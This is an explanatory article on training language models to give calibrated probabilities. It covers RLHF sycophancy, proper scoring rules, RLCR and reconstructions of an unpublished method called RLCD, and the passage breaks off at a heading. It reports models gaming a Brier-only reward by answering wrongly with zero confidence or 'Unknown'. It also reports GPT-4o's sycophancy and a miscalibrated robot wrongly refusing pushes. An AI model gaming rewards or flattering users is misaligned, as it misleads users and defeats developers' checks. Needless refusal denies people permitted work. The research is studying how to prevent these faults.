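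We can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, so the balance between rewards also mattered. In its first statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ratings given after people knew how the advice turned out might have favoured different answers.

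### Truthful comparisons can still give false probabilities

Accurate raters would remove the bias towards agreement, but they wouldn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Suppose a cube on a table slides left half the time and right half the time, and never stops in the middle. A truthful judge watches one slide, compares two of the descriptions "left", "middle" and "right", and picks the one closer to what happened. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the cube goes right, and beats "right" whenever it goes left. Each description therefore wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. A developer who converted these scores into probabilities would give "middle" a probability of one third, even though it never happens.

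*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm pushing a cube past an object. The researchers calculated the true chances of 12 outcomes by running 80 variations of each push. A small language model had already learned to predict these chances, and its estimates of the danger in new layouts were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. After further training on a truthful judge's comparisons, the model moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the 80 variations of a given push.

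Collecting more comparisons didn't fix the problem, but the shift disappeared when the same comparisons were used with a training formula that accounted for the judge's rule. The error came from treating "wins more comparisons" as if it meant "happens more often".

The model's top prediction was right about as often as before, but its probabilities had become too spread out, the opposite of the overconfidence Leng and colleagues found. With the old safety threshold, the robot wrongly refused about 13 per cent of pushes, up from 1.7 per cent.

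Shi and colleagues tested one small model on a single simulated task. They also applied the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the model's probabilities, with no separate reward model and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so their figures don't measure what RLHF does to chatbots. The figures do matter for any attempt to get calibrated probabilities from comparisons. If Zhang's reconstruction of RLCD as an extension of reward models is correct, TypeSafe would have had to deal with this problem.

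### Do users prefer sycophantic answers?

If people like sycophancy, companies that train on their users' ratings will keep reinforcing it. Experiments from 2026 disagree about whether they do.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,510 Americans making decisions about matters such as investments, taxes and sharing money. Participants discussed some of these decisions with a chatbot that had either ordinary instructions or instructions to help them feel confident in their initial view. They rated the second, more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. But the ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial view, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic version. The result suggests that people don't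 want more sycophancy than they already get, but it doesn't show that they want less.

Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a less sycophantic chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-focused version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. But in a separate test where a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the accuracy-focused version finished with 82 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 60 per cent for the version with no special instructions.

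Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, and extra sycophancy brought no benefit in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment either. People may be satisfied with about as much agreement as chatbots already offer. But Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have been reacting to a colder tone. If so, a developer could make a chatbot more accurate and keep users' approval by having it disagree more warmly.

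A third experiment found a clearer preference for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Asking people which conversation they would like to continue may therefore reward different answers from asking them which advice was better, even when the same person gives both ratings.

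## How does a reward for calibrated probabilities work?

A calibration reward gives a model its best average score when the probabilities it reports match how often each answer is right. Some simple formulas have this property, but the usual RLVR reward doesn't. Because TypeSafe has not published its reward, all the versions of RLCD below are outsiders' reconstructions and may differ from the method behind Jev.

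### How a 0-or-1 reward leads to false certainty

Suppose a decision model answers many similar questions with two options, A and B, and A is right 70 per cent of the time. If nothing in the questions indicates when B is right, a calibrated model would report 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

During RLVR, the model draws its answers according to its own probabilities. If it gives A a probability of p, its average 0-or-1 reward is:

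0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This average keeps growing until p reaches 1. The calibrated model averages 0.58, while a model that is certain of A averages 0.70. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, rewarding only the correctness of a sampled answer favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts that this reward will produce overconfident models.

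The answer key in this example is perfect, and the model learns to pick the better option, but it loses the information that A fails 30 per cent of the time. A 0-or-1 reward can cause the mode dropping that Almeida blames on RLHF, even without human ratings.

Making the reward equal to the probability the model assigned to the right answer doesn't help, because the average reward is still 0.3 + 0.4p. Song and colleagues raise this issue about Jeeves, an open decision model from PostHog whose documented reward uses the probability of the correct answer. They warn against assuming that such a reward encourages accurate probabilities.

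### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a set of reported probabilities and an outcome into a number. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule as proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best possible average score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. A rule that gives every forecast the same score is proper, since no report can beat the true one, but it is useless for training.

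The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, adds up the squared errors over all the options:

Brier score = sum of (p(k) − c(k))²

Here p(k) is the model's probability for option k, and c(k) is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

A short calculation shows that this rule is strictly proper. Suppose an option is correct with frequency q. Its squared error is (p − 1)² when it is correct and p² when it isn't, which gives an average of:

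q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model cannot change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. This holds for every option, so the average Brier score is best only when every reported probability equals the true one.

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability of the correct option:

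log loss = −ln p(correct option)

It is also strictly proper. For the questions where A is right 70 per cent of the time, the averages are:

| Probability given to A | 0-or-1 reward (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | infinite |

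Even a perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.42 on these questions, because nobody can predict the exceptions. False certainty adds another 0.18.

The two scores penalize confident mistakes differently. A single wrong answer given a probability of 1 makes the log loss infinite, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 2. Antunes and colleagues at the software company Softplan use both scores to train a model that routes court communications. The log loss strongly corrects confident mistakes, and the Brier score is bounded, so a few mislabelled examples can't dominate the training. Other developers limit the log loss instead. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), for example, the reward stops getting worse once the correct option's probability falls below about one in ten thousand.

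Both scores are already familiar in machine learning. Developers routinely train classifiers on the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. If RLCD relies on a proper scoring rule, that part of the method is decades old.

Classifiers still often end up overconfident. Each training question usually has one recorded answer, so a network that memorises those answers gets its best training score by being certain of them all. Zhuang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and still found overconfidence in every type of question. They corrected it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options, called logits, by a constant fitted on separate data. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. A survey, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), describes RLCD as using proper scoring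 rules and being calibrated "by construction". The claim about scoring rules is a guess, because the method is unpublished. Even if RLCD does use them, they would not guarantee calibration.

### A reward for a single sampled answer

The developer Anthony Maio built eve-rlcd, a small open decision model, to learn calibrated probabilities from feedback on the answers it samples. As Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, its training starts with cross-entropy on labelled examples. In the next stage, the model draws an option, a, from its own probabilities and gets this reward:

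r(a) = c(a) − p(a)

A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 gets −0.9, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets only −0.1.

If option a is correct with frequency q(a) and the model gives it probability p(a), its average reward is q(a) − p(a). This is positive when the model gives the option too little probability, negative when it gives too much, and zero when the probability is accurate. A model that reports 0.9 for an option that is right 70 per cent of the time gets an average reward of −0.2 when it draws that option, so training lowers the probability.

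The training algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise log p(a) if the reward is positive and lower it if the reward is negative, by an amount proportional to the reward. Antunes and colleagues work out the average adjustment over all the options that the model might draw:

sum of p(a) × r(a) × ∇log p(a)

= sum of (c(a) − p(a)) × ∇p(a)

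= −½ × ∇[sum of (p(a) − c(a))²]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The first step works because ∇log p(a) equals ∇p(a) divided by p(a), so the two p(a)s cancel. The second step uses the rule for differentiating a square. The quantity in the last bracket is the Brier score, so eve-rlcd's average update is exactly half the negative gradient of the Brier score. This means the average update changes the parameters in the direction that improves the score fastest, although the model is never given the score itself.

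This derivation holds the reward constant when differentiating, even though r(a) contains p(a), which depends on the parameters. The training code must do the same, using an instruction called a stop-gradient.

If a developer differentiated the average reward as a whole, the model would learn the wrong probabilities. The average reward is highest halfway between the true probabilities and an even split, so in the 70 per cent example the model would settle on 0.6. Its average reward would then be 0.02, compared with zero for the calibrated model. So eve-rlcd's method leads to calibration only because it doesn't maximise its reward in the usual sense.

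### One training step

Suppose a model answers a question with three options and gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1. The correct answer is B. The rewards are −0.7 for drawing A, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for B and −0.1 for C. The average reward, weighted by how often the model draws each option, is −0.34.

For each option, the average change to the logit is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and −0.34. The last column shows the probabilities after adding these changes to the logits once:

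| Option | Probability | Reward if drawn | Average change to logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.7 | −0.252 | 0.61 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | +0.8 | +0.228 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.1 | +0.024 | 0.11 |

The Brier score improves from 1.14 to 0.90. Although C is wrong, its probability rises slightly because A's is so far above its target that some of the probability A loses goes to C. In later steps, as B's probability grows, C's falls too.

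Cross-entropy would change the three logits by −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, which happen to be the same numbers as the rewards. The difference between the methods is much larger when a model is confidently wrong. With two options and a probability of 0.001 on the correct one, the Brier update raises the correct option's logit by 0.002, while cross-entropy raises it by 0.999. A model that learns by sampling would also draw the correct option just once in a thousand attempts. Starting with supervised training, as eve-rlcd does, therefore makes sense.

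### When is reinforcement learning necessary?

The table shows an average, but each real update depends on which option the model happens to draw:

| Option drawn | How often | Change to A | Change to B (correct) | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | −0.21 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| B | 20% | −0.56 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| C | 10% | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 |

When the model draws C, the update raises the logit of A, which is already far too high. Over many draws such errors cancel out, but they make training noisier. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. In eve-rlcd, the baseline is the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same question. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged.

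When a developer has a labelled example, c(a) is known for every option, so the developer can calculate the Brier score or log loss directly instead of sampling. Antunes and colleagues do this, which reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. They argue that reinforcement learning is the right tool when only the outcome of the chosen action is visible. For example, an office that sends a court communication to one of its units may find out whether that unit was the right one, but if it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which unit would have been.

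Zhuang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a side experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary cross-entropy gave a calibration error of 5.1 percentage points. An objective that combined the log score with other terms gave 3.9 when they calculated its gradient exactly and 5.3 when they estimated the gradient from sampled answers. The extra terms rewarded partly correct answers and getting several related questions right together, so the combined objective wasn't guaranteed to be strictly proper. The comparison still favours exact gradients for training on labelled data.

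If TypeSafe trained Jev mostly on questions with known answers, "reinforcement learning" in RLCD may describe how the company calculates its updates more than what those updates achieve. Song and colleagues make a similar point about Jev imitations in general. They found that several have no reinforcement learning stage.

### Adding noise to the logits

The open reconstructions that do use reinforcement learning differ in what they sample and how they score it:

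| Reconstruction | What training samples | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| eve-rlcd | An answer | Whether it is correct, minus its probability |
| Qwen-Audio-Jev | An answer | The Brier score, plus a score for ordered scales |
| Laya | Noise added to the logits | The log score and two other proper scores |
| OpenJev-RLCD | A passage of reasoning | A proper score for the probabilities that follow it |
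| RLCD² | A passage of reasoning | A proper score weighted towards high confidence, minus a length penalty |

*Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about recordings. Its reward differs from eve-rlcd's, but on average it equals the negative of the scoring loss. Song and colleagues confirm that the average update matches that of direct training on the score, so sampling doesn't change the training objective.

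Laya, from Convai Innovations, randomizes the probabilities instead. For each question, it adds random noise to the model's logits four times and scores the four resulting sets of probabilities. Training then moves the logits toward the noisy versions that scored above average. For example, if making option B slightly more likely improved the score, training raises B's logit. The method also adds a cross-entropy loss with equal weight.

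*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) proves that the basic method optimises a smoothed version of a proper score, and that the smoothing disappears as the noise shrinks. The distortion is small even at Laya's highest noise level, where a two-option model trained with the log score alone would settle on about 71 per cent when the true probability is 70 per cent.

Deka traced a more serious problem in Laya's code to the way it rescales rewards. The code divides them by their spread, which shrinks as training reduces the noise. This makes the updates about 3.7 times too large at first and 14 to 15 times too large by the end. Because the weight on cross-entropy stays fixed, the noisy reward gradually overwhelms it.

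To measure the effect, Deka trained a biomedical model in two designs, with three runs for each training method. Accuracy is on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the last column gives the calibration error after temperature scaling:

| Training method | Accuracy, design 1 | Accuracy, design 2 | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.2 | 68.3 | 3.8 to 4.0 |
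| Laya's released method | 67.7 | 65.3 | 3.8 to 3.9 |
| Laya's method with corrected updates | 69.2 | 67.8 | 3.7 to 3.9 |

Before temperature scaling, Laya's method had a lower calibration error than cross-entropy in design 2 (7.0 points versus 9.3). But temperature scaling, which fits a few constants after training, erased the difference and takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Deka tested only one base model, with settings taken from Laya, so better settings might help. *Chinese Decision* uses nearly the same reward, but it has no version of its two larger models trained on cross-entropy alone, so the results for those models don't show what the reward contributed.

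### Scoring the reasoning before an answer

Reinforcement learning has a clearer role in training the decision models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can differentiate a score with respect to the final probabilities, but not through the words of the reasoning, because the model samples them one at a time. So even when the correct answer is known, the developer has to sample several passages of reasoning and reward the ones that lead to better probabilities.

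*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao and Wang, 2026) introduced one such method, OpenJev-RLCD. According to Song and colleagues, the model first learns to give calibrated probabilities after reading its own reasoning, and then the same proper score also rewards the reasoning.

The company StartLux went further with RLCD², short for Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Deliberative Decisions. Its AutoThink models first answer without reasoning. If no option has a probability of at least 0.9, the model writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and answers again. The final probabilities combine both answers, with a weight of 75 per cent on the second and 25 per cent on the first.

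Zhuang and colleagues give an example in which the model had to apply a policy on data exports. The policy normally sends requests from accounts under a legal hold, like this customer's, to a human reviewer. The model initially gave "escalate" a probability of 0.567 and "approve" 0.408. It then reasoned for 159 tokens and found an exception for exports of fewer than 100 records, which covered this request for eight. Its probability for "approve", the correct answer, rose to 0.995, and the weighted average was 0.848.

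RLCD² rewards a passage of reasoning by how much it improves the score:

reward = score after reasoning − score before reasoning − 0.0001 × (tokens beyond a budget)

With the Brier score, the reasoning about the export request would receive a reward of about 0.67, because it reduced the score from 0.67 to almost zero. The released models use a different proper score that gives more weight to errors at high confidence, where software is most likely to act without a person. Under its formula, an error around 0.9 counts about three and a half times as much as an equal error around 0.5. A frozen copy of the starting model supplies both sets of probabilities, so the model in training can raise its reward only by making its reasoning more useful or shorter.

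The main benefit turned out to be shorter reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues tested the models on 2,986 questions kept out of training, with the calibration error measured after reasoning and before temperature scaling:

| Model size (parameters) | Reasoning finished within the limit | Average tokens | Final accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 89.5% → 99.3% | 1,140 → 722 | 74.4% → 74.8% | 9.0 → 8.1 |
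| 9 billion | 45.9% → 93.9% | 2,494 → 868 | 80.4% → 80.5% | 3.3 → 3.7 |
| 27 billion | 97.2% → 97.4% | 313 → 303 | 79.1% → 79.5% | 2.9 → 2.8 |

Only the smallest model's calibration improved by more than chance could explain, and temperature scaling again removed the gain. With scaling, the model's calibration error was 3.1 points before RLCD² and 3.2 after.

The team ran comparisons on an earlier version to separate the effects of the reward's parts. With the length penalty, nearly all the reasoning finished within the limit, even when random numbers replaced the score. But proper scores produced better calibration than rewarding accuracy alone. That supports the algebra, although the improvement in the finished models was small.

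Shorter reasoning also lowered scores on DecisionPivot, StartLux's benchmark of questions that need calculation. The questions usually come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail, and a model has to get both right. With a budget of 512 tokens, the smallest model's raw calibration error fell to 6.3 points, but its success rate on these pairs dropped from 60.4 to 52.9 per cent. The released version has a budget of 3,072 tokens and scored 59.9 per cent.

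StartLux's models were also better calibrated than Jev on DecisionPivot, but this is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because it was true even of the models trained without it. The AutoThink models had calibration errors of 2.4 to 5.2 points, compared with 13.8 for Jev. The Instant models, trained with cross-entropy and temperature scaling but no reinforcement learning, had errors of 5.1 to 7.3 points.

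Zhuang and colleagues also found that calibration can disappear when software selects among responses. They used their 9-billion-parameter model to judge whether other models' responses were correct. When it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the response was right 92 per cent of the time. When the software kept only the highest-scoring of 32 responses, those in the same range were right 78 per cent of the time. Picking the highest score favours responses that the judge has overrated. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it trains the judge on individual responses.

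### Could RLCD be an extended reward model?

Zhang's reconstruction treats RLCD as an extension of the reward models used in RLHF. The two are mathematically closer than the terms "ratings" and "calibration" suggest, because the standard loss for a reward model is already a strictly proper scoring rule, the log loss, with the rater's choice as the outcome.

A reward model that predicts a 60 per cent preference for a wrong answer can therefore be perfectly calibrated about raters. RLHF then exaggerates that preference by training a chatbot to earn as much reward as possible. A decision model could skip that step and report the 60 per cent, but it would still predict raters' choices unless its outcome labels recorded whether answers were correct.

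The labels matter just as much in the other reconstructions. StartLux's training data combines human annotations, answers computed by programs and labels from other AI models. According to Song and colleagues, AutoTrust-JEV-27B, another open imitation, learned mainly from the probabilities that Jev returned. On those examples, the model gets its best score by reproducing Jev's probabilities, including the wrong ones.

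## What happens when language models are trained on calibration rewards?

In published experiments, calibration rewards make language models much better calibrated on the kind of question they were trained on, usually with little loss of accuracy. The gains on unfamiliar questions are smaller and less reliable. These experiments are the closest evidence there is on how a method like RLCD might behave, because they use published rewards on openly available models, but none of them tests Jev's own training.

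### Rewarding right answers and accurate confidence

A decision model can give a probability to every option on its list. Damani and colleagues worked with models that write their own answers, where listing every possible answer is impractical. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with the answer, and then states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is:

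reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer gets a reward of 0.96 and a wrong one gets −0.64. The squared term is the Brier score for the single stated confidence.

Without the first c in the formula, the model could get a perfect score on every question by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it did this, and its calibration error and accuracy both fell to zero.

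Including c in the reward encourages the model to give correct answers and report its confidence honestly. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, while a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 gets a reward of 0.

The same repair doesn't work with the logarithmic score. The table compares the average reward for a calibrated model under both versions:

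| Chance that the model's best answer is right | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, which is higher than the average score for an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. A bigger bonus for correctness would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the log score's penalties have no limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose if the bonus is large enough. For the Brier score, a bonus of 1 is just enough.

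They confirmed this in a guessing game with five options, where the model had to predict the next draw after seeing at most five earlier ones. The model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34 per cent of the time, with a calibration error of 2 percentage points. But on a more ordinary question-answering task, the log-score model behaved normally and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier-score model.

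Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the problem in ordinary datasets too. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. The table gives its accuracy:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
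| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50 per cent. The model gave up mostly on the harder questions, sometimes answering only "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same penalty did almost no damage on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A developer who checked only the calibration error could mistake this behaviour for success.

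### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba that had only its original training on text. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To make the model face real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

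| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error (points) | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLVR plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy on HotpotQA to within a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar questions, RLVR made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the error. That still left the model's confidence 21 points away from its accuracy on average, which is too far for software to rely on a confidence threshold.

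The RLVR model had never been trained to state its confidence, so part of the gap might have come from how the researchers asked for it. To check, they gave it the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty that the RLCR model received. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34, while the RLCR model had an error of 9 even without the written analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a little came from the written analysis.

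The separate confidence model in the third row is a stronger baseline, coming within 4 points of RLCR on HotpotQA. In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, both had an error of 10 points, compared with 26 for RLVR. The separate model was also better than RLCR at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. This approach requires running two large models instead of one, but it lets a developer get good probabilities on familiar questions without changing the reward of the model that answers.

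Averages across datasets can also make a badly calibrated model look better than it is. The RLVR model reported between 85 and 100 per cent confidence on practically everything. The models got about 90 per cent of the questions right on CommonsenseQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets, so the RLVR model looked well calibrated there by coincidence.

RLCR has so far worked on every model that Damani and colleagues tried, but better on some than on others. On HotpotQA, the error for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was 9 points after RLCR and 38 after RLVR. For the newer Qwen3-8B, it was 23 and 36. RLCR models could also give inconsistent confidence levels. When a model gives several incompatible answers to the same question in separate attempts, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100 per cent. The total was close to 100 per cent on HotpotQA but above 100 per cent on unfamiliar questions.

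In one variant, the researchers trained the model to imitate 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis before training it on mathematics with RLCR. It had the lowest calibration error of all, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 for plain RLCR. It often worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then put an apparently random number in the answer field, a fault that calibration error alone would not have revealed. Telling the model not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8 per cent.

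### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to treat the model's answer as fixed and reward only its confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewarding Doubt*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Because the reward could not affect the choice of answer, they could safely use the log score, with limits on its most extreme values.

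On TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, calibration error fell from 34.6 to 2.3 points and accuracy stayed at 63.1 per cent. Again, a simpler method did about as well on questions like those used in training. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right, had an error of 1.9 points. The probe also had the lower error on all four other models tested.

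Reinforcement learning did better when the questions changed. On medical exam questions, the retrained model's error was 11.5 points, compared with 21.0 for the probe and 44.8 for the original model. On CommonsenseQA, however, its error was 29.3 points, slightly higher than the original model's 28.2. The retrained model was still better than the original there at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so its confidence scores were more useful for ranking answers, though no more accurate as probabilities.

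The method is limited as a way to make a model more truthful, because Llama will usually repeat the wrong answers it gave before the training, with lower stated confidence. Damani and colleagues tested a similar restriction on their RLVR model, rewarding only the analysis and the confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 8 points, compared with 3 for RLCR, which trains the answer and the confidence together.

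### Learning when to decline

A stated probability is useful only if someone acts on it, often by withholding the answer when the probability is low. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets out a reward that includes this option, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50 per cent when λ is 1 and 90 per cent when λ is 9.

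A fixed penalty suits only one level of caution. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model that could adjust to each user's level. In their most direct attempt, they put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match. This failed because the model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and declined too often even when the prompt specified no penalty for mistakes.

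The team then had the model state a confidence, p, and calculated the reward as an average over a hypothetical population of users. Each user has a different threshold between 0 and 1 and accepts the answer only if p reaches it. With the points rescaled to stay between −1 and 1, the average reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. Since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)², this is the same as the RLCR reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score. The RLCR reward therefore also serves users best on average, if every threshold is equally common among them.

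Wu and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. The calibration error below is a smoothed version of ECE:

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME error (points) | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
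| Before training | 29.1% | 63 | 6.2% | 82 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 39.5% | 18 | 5.8% | 46 |
| 0-or-1 reward, confidence from the critic | 38.7% | 6 | 3.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 16 | 43.8% | 10 |

A model trained in the usual way, with a reward of 0 or 1, had an error of 56 points on BeyondAIME when asked to state its confidence. The third row uses the critic, a second network that the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains alongside the model to predict the reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction is a probability of being right, and it was the best-calibrated figure on BeyondAIME. So RLVR can leave the chatbot overconfident while producing a critic that estimates the chatbot's accuracy well.

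The critic's estimates did not carry over well to SimpleQA. The model trained to state its own confidence did better, and Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. They note that its calibration error on SimpleQA, 46 points, was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45. But the model was right only 6 per cent of the time, so an error that large means it typically reported far more confidence than its accuracy justified. Training on mathematics had reduced its overconfidence somewhat, but not nearly enough for obscure facts.

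### Why reasoning can hide uncertainty

Jev reports probabilities over fixed options instead of writing a confidence figure. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) describe the closest experiment to this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 to answer multiple-choice questions or to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with only 500 examples per task. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

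These are the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, after training on CommonsenseQA. It had not practised on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions:

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA error (points) | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 16.8 | 91.6% | 7.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 81.3% | 6.0 | 91.8% | 4.3 |
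| RLVR | 83.8% | 14.8 | 94.4% | 4.9 |
| RLVR with a calibration term | 82.4% | 10.6 | 95.6% | 1.8 |

Supervised training with cross-entropy gave much better probabilities than RLVR, but less accurate answers. Only the RLVR model reasoned before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

The trouble came from the models' reasoning. The researchers sampled 64 lines of reasoning for each training question from the untrained models. In about 95 to almost 100 per cent of them, depending on the model and task, the model gave its final option a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. Reinforcement learning can only make some of a model's existing responses more common, and these models produced hardly any with moderate confidence.

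In a further test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option at least 92 per cent of the time, and was still almost certain of its answer. So when the model picks an option, it is mostly restating the conclusion of its reasoning. The probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, so it can be high even when the reasoning is wrong.

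Yaldiz and colleagues responded by training the final choice separately. Their extra term pushes the probability of the model's choice towards 1 if the choice is right, and pushes the probabilities towards an even split if it is wrong. This removed the most extreme overconfidence, but the term isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model picks one of two options and is right 70 per cent of the time. The target is 1 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, so the extra term alone would push the probability towards 0.85 rather than 0.7. That may be one reason the method left more error on CommonsenseQA than cross-entropy did.

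RLCR avoids the problem because the model writes its confidence as a separate number after reviewing its reasoning. A developer who wants both reasoning and probabilities over options needs a similar method, such as the two-stage training in OpenJev-RLCD.

### Matching what the model "believes"

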